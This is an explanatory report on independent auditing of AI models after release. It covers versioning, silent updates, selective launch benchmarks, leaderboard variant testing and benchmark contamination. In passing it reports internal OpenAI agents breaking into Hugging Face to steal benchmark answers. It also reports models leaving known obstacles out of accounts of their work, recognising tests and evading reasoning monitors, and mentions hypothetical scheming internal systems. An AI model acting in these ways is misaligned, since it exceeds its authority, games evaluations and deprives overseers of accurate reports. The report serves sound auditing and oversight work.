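# Independent auditing of AI models after release, and how release cycles affect it

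## What is released, and what an audit after release examines

A post-deployment audit is a structured check of an AI model or product that the public already uses, done by people independent of its developer, against stated claims or standards. University researchers, nonprofit testing groups, journalists and government institutes all do such audits, and most of them have no more access than an ordinary customer. The practice is young and takes its vocabulary from financial auditing and computer security as much as from machine learning, so people may use "audit" to mean quite different kinds of work.

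### The parts of a release

GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, is a convenient example because its history is publicly documented from launch to shutdown date. At its centre is the model, the trained neural network that turns input text into an answer. Few people use a model on its own. ChatGPT users interacted with a system, meaning the model plus the instructions, filters, tools and product around it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a "single auto-switching system", in which software called a router sent each question either to a quick model or to a slower "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering. Programmers used GPT-5 through the API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model and receive its answers.

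*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how AI companies disclose changes to models already in use, points out that Microsoft's Azure cloud service filters content by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. GPT-5 therefore behaves differently on the two services, and a finding about it is hard to interpret unless the auditor states which one was tested.

A model's name may also not identify one fixed version. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, while an alias is a name that the developer can point to a different version. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists three dates in 2026 when the alias `chat-latest`, which follows whatever model paying ChatGPT users currently get, moved to a new version: August 6, October 7 and November 24. A study run on `chat-latest` in September and repeated in December would therefore test two different models.

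When developers launch a model, they publish scores and a long document called a system card. The scores come mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that allow comparison between models. The system card describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 ran to forty pages and included safety scores by category. But it called the models `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, and Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in it linking those names to a dated snapshot. An auditor who buys access to `gpt-5-2025-08-07` therefore cannot tell whether the published scores are for that version. None of the nine developers in their study gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one described in the safety document.

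Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do through the choice of settings, prompts, tools and effort. It matters because a weak result may come from the tester's set-up rather than from the model. A setting can also change while its label stays the same, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the model's thinking time on the Standard and Light settings because users preferred faster answers. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and corrected this on February 4. Anyone who tested GPT-5.2 on Extended during those 25 days got less thinking than the setting had previously provided.

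### From training to retirement

| Stage | GPT-5's dates | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Before August 2025 | Whatever the developer publishes |
| Internal use | Before August 2025 | Nothing, unless the company lets them in |
| Testing before launch | Before August 2025 | A near-final model, by invitation |
| Announcement | August 7, 2025 | System card and benchmark scores |
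| Public use | From August 7, 2025 | The live product, for anyone with an account |
| Updates | For example October 3, 2025 | Behaviour before and after, if somebody kept earlier results |
| Successor | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Old and new versions side by side |
| Retirement | February 13, 2026 in ChatGPT; December 11, 2026 for the API snapshot | Saved records |

Testing before launch gets most of the policy attention. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes it as a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests that ends in a decision about release, so an invited evaluator may report on a version that the developer then changed. Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release in September 2026. Under a standard that several evaluation groups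 have adopted, evaluators usually need 20 or more.

Evaluators differ in how independent they are of the company. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places them on a spectrum from first-party (in-house) through second-party (under contract) to third-party (independent), and criticizes policy debate for focusing on in-house and contracted testing before launch. Some evaluators can be hard to place on this spectrum. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, takes no payment from developers but accepts access and free usage. It lists fifteen model evaluations, twelve of which it did in partnership with the developer, including the one of GPT-5. The three without company involvement were all of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

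Developers keep changing a product after launch. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and is not publicly disclosed. They sort changes into the model layer (new weights), the system layer (instructions, filters, routing, tools, the amount of computation per answer) and the surface layer (differences between the chatbot and the API, or a switch of model in mid-conversation). OpenAI's update of October 3, 2025 changed both the model and system layers. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant, its quick model, to respond better to people in distress. It also changed the router, which had been sending such conversations to reasoning models, so that it would often send them to the retrained Instant. An audit from September of how ChatGPT treats a suicidal user therefore examined a different model and different routing from those in place after the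 update.

That update was not silent on the loose definition, since OpenAI announced it. For scoring purposes, though, Abraham and Bucknall require the disclosure to tie the change to a specific named version and an effective date. In its note, OpenAI gave a product name but no snapshot, and said only that the rollout was starting. An auditor could not tell from this which of two users had the new behaviour on October 4.

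A company may also retire a model from different products at different times. GPT-5 was available in ChatGPT for about six months and will have been available in the API for sixteen. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gives at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model from the API, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. Once OpenAI withdraws a snapshot, outsiders can no longer rerun a disputed test on it, except perhaps a customer who arranges dedicated capacity.

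### Four activities that share a name

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. Completing a difficult task shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may be due to poor elicitation, so a report of failure needs a much fuller account of the test settings than a report of success.

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, comes from computer security, where specialists attack a system to find its weak points. With a chatbot, this may mean coaxing it into giving instructions that its filters should block. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, practitioners mainly aim for coverage, a complete view of the ways a system can do harm, although the discipline has no coherent theory behind it. Without such a theory, nobody can say what share of the possible harms a team has tested for. Red teaming can prove that a system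 has a flaw, but even a hundred failed attacks are little evidence that it has none.

To verify a claim, an auditor checks whether something the developer has published is true. Checking a safety score in GPT-5's system card, for example, would require the same version of the model, comparable prompts and the same scoring rule. When an auditor checks a system against a standard instead of a claim, the choice of standard can determine the result. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, so that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in either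 group. Both sides used the same data, so an auditor who had not chosen a definition of fairness in advance could have reached either conclusion.

An incident investigation tries to explain something that has gone wrong. In 2026 agents running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, trying to understand what the agents had done and how they had coordinated it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants companies to log such episodes systematically and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation,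 including into what "motives" drove the agents. Such investigations require internal records that a customer with an API key cannot see.

Whether to call all four "audits" is partly a matter of preference. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of evaluations, uses "audit" for any evaluation that an organisation carries out systematically, and "evaluation" for the underlying test. Other writers define "audit" more strictly.

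### Frontier AI auditing and the audit of one product

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most demanding definition of an audit in wide circulation. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, and verification as confirming that a specific claim is true. An assessment may involve either or both. An audit must be systematic and evidence-based, and it must provide assurance that information is accurate or that an organisation is meeting a standard. A benchmark score by itself is therefore an evaluation but not an audit, because it doesn't provide that assurance.

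Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and ...", together with evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best, and their paper concentrates on those whose weights are not public. It proposes four levels of assurance, which rise with the auditor's access and effort. An audit covers the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that, as of December 2025, auditing in this sense did not yet exist.

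A post-deployment audit of one product is much narrower. It examines what the company sells, usually from the outside, and doesn't directly assess how the company guards its weights or who can overrule its safety staff. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws the wrong conclusion about a whole system from accurate findings about one part. The auditor may examine the flagship model and miss a riskier version elsewhere in the portfolio. For instance, OpenAI offers models specially trained for hacking, such as GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved security professionals. The auditor may also test a different configuration from the one the public gets. A system can also be unsafe even when each part seems safe, as when a model refuses a harmful request in a chat window but carries it out step by step inside an agent.

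These are good reasons to state the scope of a product audit modestly, but weaker reasons not to do one. Anyone can test a public chatbot without the company's invitation, so the company has less say over the timing and wording of the results. The audit also tests the product people use. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that no single party sees everything, because internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often encounter behaviour that never appeared in controlled tests.

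### What comes to light only after launch

Some facts about a model arise only when people use it. Vadlamani and colleagues list changes in the data a system receives, users adapting to its answers, and unplanned uses. Who uses the model also matters, because teachers drafting lesson plans and programmers fixing code make such different demands on it that an average over all users may describe neither group.

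Wide use exposes a model's faults quickly. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The version was meant to improve the length of responses, but OpenAI's automated monitoring of live traffic detected a rise in content flags. Outsiders do not see that traffic and have to piece together similar evidence from user reports. *FLARE-AI* points to a proposal for aggregating individual reports as an evaluation method in its own right.

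Other faults are in the software around the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a bug in how images reached the models, which had degraded their understanding of pictures. It advised customers who use image inputs to rerun their evaluations. Any image scores from those three days reflect a defect that has since been fixed, and that any testing before launch had missed.

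Businesses also integrate models with their own databases, tools and staff, and a failure may come from the integration. Vadlamani and colleagues adapt six kinds of audit from a report by NIST, the American standards agency. These examine whether the system still performs its task, whether the infrastructure around it is reliable, how people understand and rely on its output, whether it withstands attack, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society at large. Outsiders can do some of this auditing with an ordinary account. The study of how people rely on the output is the least developed, since, according to Vadlamani and colleagues, it has no good benchmarks and it is unclear where to begin.

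Live use is therefore a better guide to real behaviour than a laboratory test, though a messier one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to be sure test results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. An auditor after launch has the same difficulty, but can also observe the model in real use.

### Risks that arise before any release

Companies use their newest models internally, sometimes for months, and never sell some of them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, considers what might happen if a company used a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues aims its makers did not intend, to automate AI research. The damage could be done before the public had heard of the model. This scenario was hypothetical when the primer appeared. The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that harm to outsiders can start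 inside a laboratory, though it was far milder than the scenario.

METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) concludes from METR's own work that a company-wide risk assessment, repeated at intervals, is "much more promising" for risks from misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) than an assessment of a single model at its public launch. METR wrote the report for its supporters and describes such a company-wide project in it, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. Still, the later break-in supports this conclusion. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so an audit of a public product would not have examined it.

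## How launch benchmarks and announcements shape a model's reputation

A model already has a reputation by the time an outsider can start auditing it. Much of that reputation comes from numbers the developer picked, which also influence what people think is worth checking. The developer runs a test and puts the result in a launch chart, journalists repeat it, ranking sites add their own figures, and a buyer picks a model. The choices people make at each step can skew the model's reputation even when every number is accurate.

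### From the test run to the launch chart

A benchmark score depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and carries out its moves. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments meant to measure how efficiently AI learns new skills. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that run used a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers cannot get. On the benchmark's standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

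The higher number can be defended, since a harness that suits the model is a legitimate part of elicitation. But a buyer can't learn which model is better by comparing 99.9% with a rival's score from the standard harness. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives both figures, though its headline overstates the harness's role, since Astra got most of the way without OpenAI's software. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, calling Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. The foundation's organisers also cautioned that a near-perfect score on closed puzzles does not prove general intelligence, which is roughly what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested to reporters at the launch.

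OpenAI changed some of Astra's published results on launch day. 凤凰网's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Fortune magazine, tracks the changes using Internet Archive copies of the announcement. From 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. Eastern, the page listed Astra's hallucination rate (roughly, how often a model makes things up) as 4.2%. By 5:20, when most readers could finally open the page, the rate was 2% and four other metrics had changed. Some of the changes made Astra look better, and some lowered the scores of models from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

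OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points with the model checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that it had corrected the figures to reflect its best estimate of what users would get. That is plausible, and Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, said that developers often adjust scores in the last hours before a release. But a few points matter a lot when a rate is near zero, and in this case they halved it. Readers can check a launch claim by saving the page on the first day and looking at it again a week later.

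A developer can also leave a benchmark out of its announcement. GDPval is OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks across 44 occupations. According to *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, from the personal newsletter Tech Trenches, OpenAI included no GDPval result in either the GPT-6 Astra announcement or the system card. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs its own adaptation of the dataset. Its September 9 review found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the usual Elo scale, that gap means a judge comparing their work would prefer the older model's about 56% of the time. The firm also reported that Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

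Nobody outside OpenAI knows why GDPval was missing, and the firm's version may not match OpenAI's. GDPval returned in November, when OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and reported that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 6.2 percentage points on GDPval v2, an internal successor to the test. If GPT-6 Astra's score had dropped on OpenAI's version as it did on the firm's, part of that gain only made up for the earlier drop.

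### The rival's settings, and the headline

The same November announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, "at just 5% of the cost". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" effort setting and compared it with Fable at maximum. The article also reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model was used.

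The nine missing tasks look suspicious but probably matter little. They make up 7.4% of the exam, so Fable would have needed to score about 75 points higher on them than on the rest to close the 5.5-point gap. The effort setting matters more, because running Fable at maximum effort raises both its score and its cost. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Fable leads the Artificial Analysis overall index at maximum effort and ties with Astra at 62 points when Fable runs at xhigh. OpenAI's comparison shows a buyer who would never pay for the maximum setting that Astra is cheaper, but not by how much. Mowshowitz describes the launch charts as "somewhat selected" and says some include only OpenAI's models.

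IBTimes UK put the 5% figure in its headline, attributed to OpenAI, and mentioned the mismatched settings in the third paragraph. The reporting was decent, but someone who read only the headline would see just the company's number. Journalists also made some of the corrections after the GPT-6 Astra launch. Fortune compared the archived pages, and The Next Web, where Constantin's article ran, published the 62.7% figure within three days. These corrections reached readers after the launch had already shaped their first impression.

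### The Llama 4 variant

Public leaderboards should be a check on launch claims, since developers do not run them, but the score a developer advertises may come from a different version of the model than the one it releases. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard, anyone can type a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the launch text, which the developer and blogger Simon Willison preserved, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, advertised Llama 4 Maverick's value for money with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Meta let people download a different version.

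Days later LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head votes. The experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reprinted, that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site changed its policies and scored the public version. AiNews reports that the public version ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

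Whether Meta cheated is disputed. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* itself points out that LMArena had not expressly forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". But Meta failed to warn readers that the score did not apply to the model they could download. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. The public model was still respectable. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at release on an index that the research group computes from many benchmarks. So Meta seems to have oversold a decent model, and an auditor who checked only whether the score of 1417 was real would have missed the problem.

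### Private testing and quiet removal

Three weeks after the Llama 4 launch, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a broader criticism of the leaderboard itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers and found that LMArena let a few companies test many variants under anonymous names and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and 43 counting the separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten. No academic laboratory had any, which led Singh and colleagues to think that only some providers knew they could do this.

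The harm comes from how the site calculates its ranking. LMArena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a skill number so that the difference between two numbers predicts how often one beats the other. It assumes that each score is an unbiased estimate. Any score from a limited number of votes includes some luck, so a company that enters N variants and keeps the best one also keeps the best luck:

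E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

Here β̂ₖ is the measured skill of variant k and E is the average over many repetitions. The inequality holds whenever there are at least two variants with the same underlying skill and their measured scores vary at all.

Singh and colleagues then tested this on the live site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Because the copies were identical, the difference was noise, and it was smaller than the margin of error on either score, about 20 points each way. A company that published only the higher score would still have moved ahead of four other models without improving its own. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

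The defense that picking the best candidate is ordinary product development that benefits users holds only if the chosen variant really is better and the company then releases it. The identical copies show that an apparent improvement can be unreal, and Llama 4 shows that a company can release a different variant from the one it tested. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model on the leaderboard matches the one the public can buy.

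Other practices also favoured the large companies. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that LMArena had almost stopped showing to voters without announcing it, compared with 47 on its official list of deprecated models. About 64% of these silently deprecated models were open-weight or fully open-source, so anyone can download them. The site also showed models from Google and OpenAI far more often, in up to 34% of a day's votes, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the startup Reka. Each appearance gives a developer that serves its own model another real user's prompt, which is useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its results on other tasks hardly improved.

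*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from these findings that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find an answer, not how a model performs in long, consequential work. The votes on the Llama 4 variant fit that reading. But LMArena became popular because multiple-choice tests had stopped resembling what people do with chatbots, and its votes are at least some evidence of how models handle real prompts.

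Eight of the thirteen researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to LMArena about its treatment. This conflict of interest, which they disclose, is a reason to be careful with their interpretation of the site's motives. It matters much less for the experiment on identical copies, which anyone allowed to enter two models could repeat. They mainly recommend that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

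A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model displaced it on November 20, and a different Google model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that a company could regain first place so quickly unless it was testing several variants at once. A quick succession of "best" models may therefore partly reflect how many variants each company has ready.

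### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

A benchmark can mislead even when nobody games it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real bug reports in twelve open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after experienced engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and scores on it became a standard part of launch announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* withdrew the company's endorsement of the benchmark.

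One of OpenAI's two reasons was that the tests were faulty. Its engineers audited 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Often a hidden test required a detail that was missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, so correct solutions failed. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models were already at 80.9%.

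The other reason was contamination: models had been trained on the problems and their answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) over 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce some of the original human-written fixes or the exact wording of problem statements. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI's staff had judged almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled when a later version of the software had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, and the industry's best score had risen by 6 points over the previous six months, so memorization could explain the whole rise, though this doesn't prove that it does.

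OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on the new benchmark climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited the benchmark in the same way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Automated reviewers had confirmed faults in 200 of the 731 tasks, and human engineers in 249. This time some tests rejected good fixes and others accepted incomplete ones, so an auditor can't correct an old score by assuming that it was too low or too high.

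The February statement goes against OpenAI's own interest, because it includes evidence that the company's models had memorised answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* supports it, labelling the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI now favours tests that experts write in private, which keeps the answers out of training data but also prevents outsiders from using the questions to check scores. GDPval v2 is internal, so outsiders cannot verify the 6.2-point gain.

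### What an outside test changes

On the day GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed it second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2. That largely supports OpenAI's account, including its claim to lead on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. But on Artificial Analysis' coding index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as GPT-6 Astra, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below its predecessor. Sol had become more likely to leave key facts out of its answers.

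The most useful result for anyone who relies on the model's facts is easy to miss. In AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual recall, Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis gave that figure in a chart caption, while its list of key takeaways praised Astra's factual knowledge, which it ranked second to Fable 5.2 by accuracy. Both statements are true. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

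incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

so the correct answers drop out altogether. The 59% does not mean that Astra gets most questions wrong. It means that when Astra lacks the right answer, it states a wrong one 59% of the time, and otherwise declines or answers in part. On the same measure, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 4%.

Which model ranks first depends on the measure. In the early November results, before GPT-6.2 came out, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of all questions right. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions and left about ten unanswered. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out at about 59 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 36 unanswered. An overall index doesn't show which model better suits a particular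 use. A company that wants a research assistant whose work a specialist will check might choose Fable, while Carbon looks much safer for a service that gives the public medical or legal facts.

Artificial Analysis's September and November hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra can't be compared, because the test changed in between. In September the firm reported 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, under the heading that the new model "hallucinates half as much". In October it removed questions that had become too easy, which by itself lowered most models' scores, so the rise to 59% in November may have come from the change in questions. The firm's index also changed between launches. GPT-6 Astra had 53 points in September and about 57 in November, with no announced change to the model. OpenAI's 2% hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra contradicts Artificial Analysis's 51% only if the two tests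 used similar questions and the same denominator.

Outside testers also make choices that can affect a model's reputation. Artificial Analysis decides which evaluations go into its index and which findings lead an article. A week before the GPT-6.2 launch, it introduced a benchmark in partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it ranks. It publishes its definitions and has checked for leaked questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience were almost identical, as one would expect if developers had not trained on the public part. These results don't show whether an auditor could rerun the test independently.

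### Advertising and disclosure

Launch documents can be seen as advertising, because the developer picks the tests, the settings and the rivals, and sometimes writes the test. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra the company's "most aligned model" and supports this with a new evaluation that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. In that evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. This may well be a real improvement, but OpenAI designed the test with a known failure in mind, and a new model is most likely to pass that kind of test.

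System cards are harder to dismiss as advertising because they can include unfavourable results. In thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes such results from the card for the November models. OpenAI reported that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, and that their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) had worsened, a problem it partly mitigated before release. It also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising that it might be under test) and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, credited the company with reporting these results plainly.

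The two views are more compatible than they seem. A company has little reason to invent a weakness, so an auditor can give unfavourable statements in a system card more credence than favourable ones in a launch post, and can use them to decide what to investigate. But the developer also chooses what the card includes, and GPT-6 Astra's card, though detailed, had no GDPval score. Mowshowitz remarks that much of what is in a card needs to be there "in case something goes wrong", so the card partly protects the developer.

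### Buyers and the public

The claim that published scores affect what people believe and buy rests on inference. Singh and colleagues write that Chatbot Arena has enormous influence over the media, the industry and academia, and cite newspaper coverage, but they did not measure that influence. Companies' behaviour is better evidence, though indirect. Meta prepared 27 variants for the leaderboard and OpenAI corrected a chart within hours, which shows that they expect scores to matter to customers or investors. They could be wrong about how much.

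Some evidence suggests that a model's reputation can differ from its rank. Mowshowitz found that users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra were mostly negative despite its high rank. Users complained that it solved very hard problems but misjudged what they had asked for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". However, people who post opinions about a new model in its first two weeks are not a representative sample of its customers, and a business that chooses a model by price and benchmark scores may never read their posts.

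Llama 4 would be a good case for directly measuring how a leaderboard ranking influences a model's reputation. LMArena replaced a flattering score with a poor one while the public model stayed the same, so a change in downloads or press coverage around that date could indicate the ranking's influence. However, the bad publicity came at the same time, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

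## Choosing the claims and pinning down the version to test

An auditor must first decide which of the developer's claims to check and which version of the product to check them on. Choosing claims is hard because developers write launch material to impress buyers and rarely state what result would prove a claim wrong. The version can also be hard to pin down, because one name, like OpenAI's `chat-latest`, can refer to different versions over time.

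### From a launch sentence to a testable claim

A claim is testable once it has a population (the tasks or conversations it covers), a setting (the product and its configuration), a measure (what the auditor counts) and a threshold (the result at which the claim fails). Auditors may have to supply much of this themselves, as with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, put the model's performance 10 to 20 points above that of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, or of other frontier models. Her claim gives a rough threshold but says little about the population, setting or measure.

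The claim could apply to many kinds of task, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists scores for dozens of benchmarks, from coding to health care. A gain of ten points is impossible on any test where Opus 4.8 already scored above 90%. An auditor has to pick one kind of task, such as new programming problems that neither model can have seen in training, and defend the choice.

The setting needs even more care. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations can use, but Anthropic added classifiers to it. These detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects, and either block them or pass them to an Opus model. Anthropic reports that Fable scores about the same as Opus 4.8 where the classifiers trigger, so the ten-point claim fails by design in those fields. The card labels some scores as Mythos 5 and others as Fable 5, and an auditor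 who overlooks a Mythos 5 label will end up testing a claim about a product the public can't buy. Two days after the launch, Anthropic also corrected the effort setting at which Fable did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, from "max" to "high".

The same card contains a good safety claim to test. Anthropic reported that the new model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website, had largely dealt with this. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation. The claim covers only the chat website, because a company that builds a companion app on Anthropic's API writes its own instructions and doesn't get the fix. Anthropic put no number on "largely", so the auditor must choose one before seeing any results.

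| | Capability claim | Safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Launch wording, in short | 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 | Worse answers about suicide and self-harm, largely fixed |
| Population | New programming tasks, written after both models' training | Conversations of several turns, in English, in which an adult mentions suicidal thoughts |
| Setting | API, both models at high effort with the same harness, no fallback | claude.ai with default settings; a separate run through the API without Anthropic's instructions |
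| Measure | Share of tasks whose hidden tests pass | Share of conversations that two clinicians, unaware of the model, judge unsafe by a written standard |
| Threshold | Fails if the gap is clearly below 10 points | Holds only if the data rule out a rise of 5 points or more over Opus 4.8 |

Under the two thresholds, Anthropic's capability claim stands unless the evidence goes against it, but the safety claim fails without supporting evidence, because a small test that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one.

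### Which claims to test first

Few auditors can test more than a handful of claims from a 319-page card. Which claims they choose depends mostly on how much harm would follow if the claim were false, how many people rely on it, and what the test costs.

If potential harm were the only criterion, the first claim to test would be Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5 falls short of its higher threshold for biological weapons, which concerns novel agents. Anthropic called this judgment much less clear than it was for earlier models. But an outsider with an API key would learn little by trying to repeat the tests behind it. In one, six PhD-level biologists worked for 16 hours, paired with specialists in using language models. Others used a version of the model that lacks the usual safeguards and isn't available to ordinary customers.

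The claim that the model very rarely refuses harmless requests is at the other extreme. If it is false, the harm is modest, but nearly every user is exposed to it. Testing it takes only a list of harmless prompts and a count of refusals. There is also some reason to doubt the claim, because Anthropic wrote that it put the coverage of its classifiers ahead of their precision to launch sooner, and Penn acknowledged that the classifiers would block some benign requests at first.

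The suicide claim sits between the two. It affects a minority of users, but the harm could be fatal, and the amount of work depends heavily on how small a rise the test must rule out. If both models fail in about 5% of conversations, ruling out a rise of two percentage points takes roughly 1,470 conversations per model, while ruling out five points takes about 235. With two clinicians reading every conversation, even the five-point test requires 940 readings across both models. Five points is a coarse margin for so serious a harm, and the auditor should say so in the write-up. This would still be the first of these claims to test, and adding the refusal claim would take little extra work.

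### What to write down

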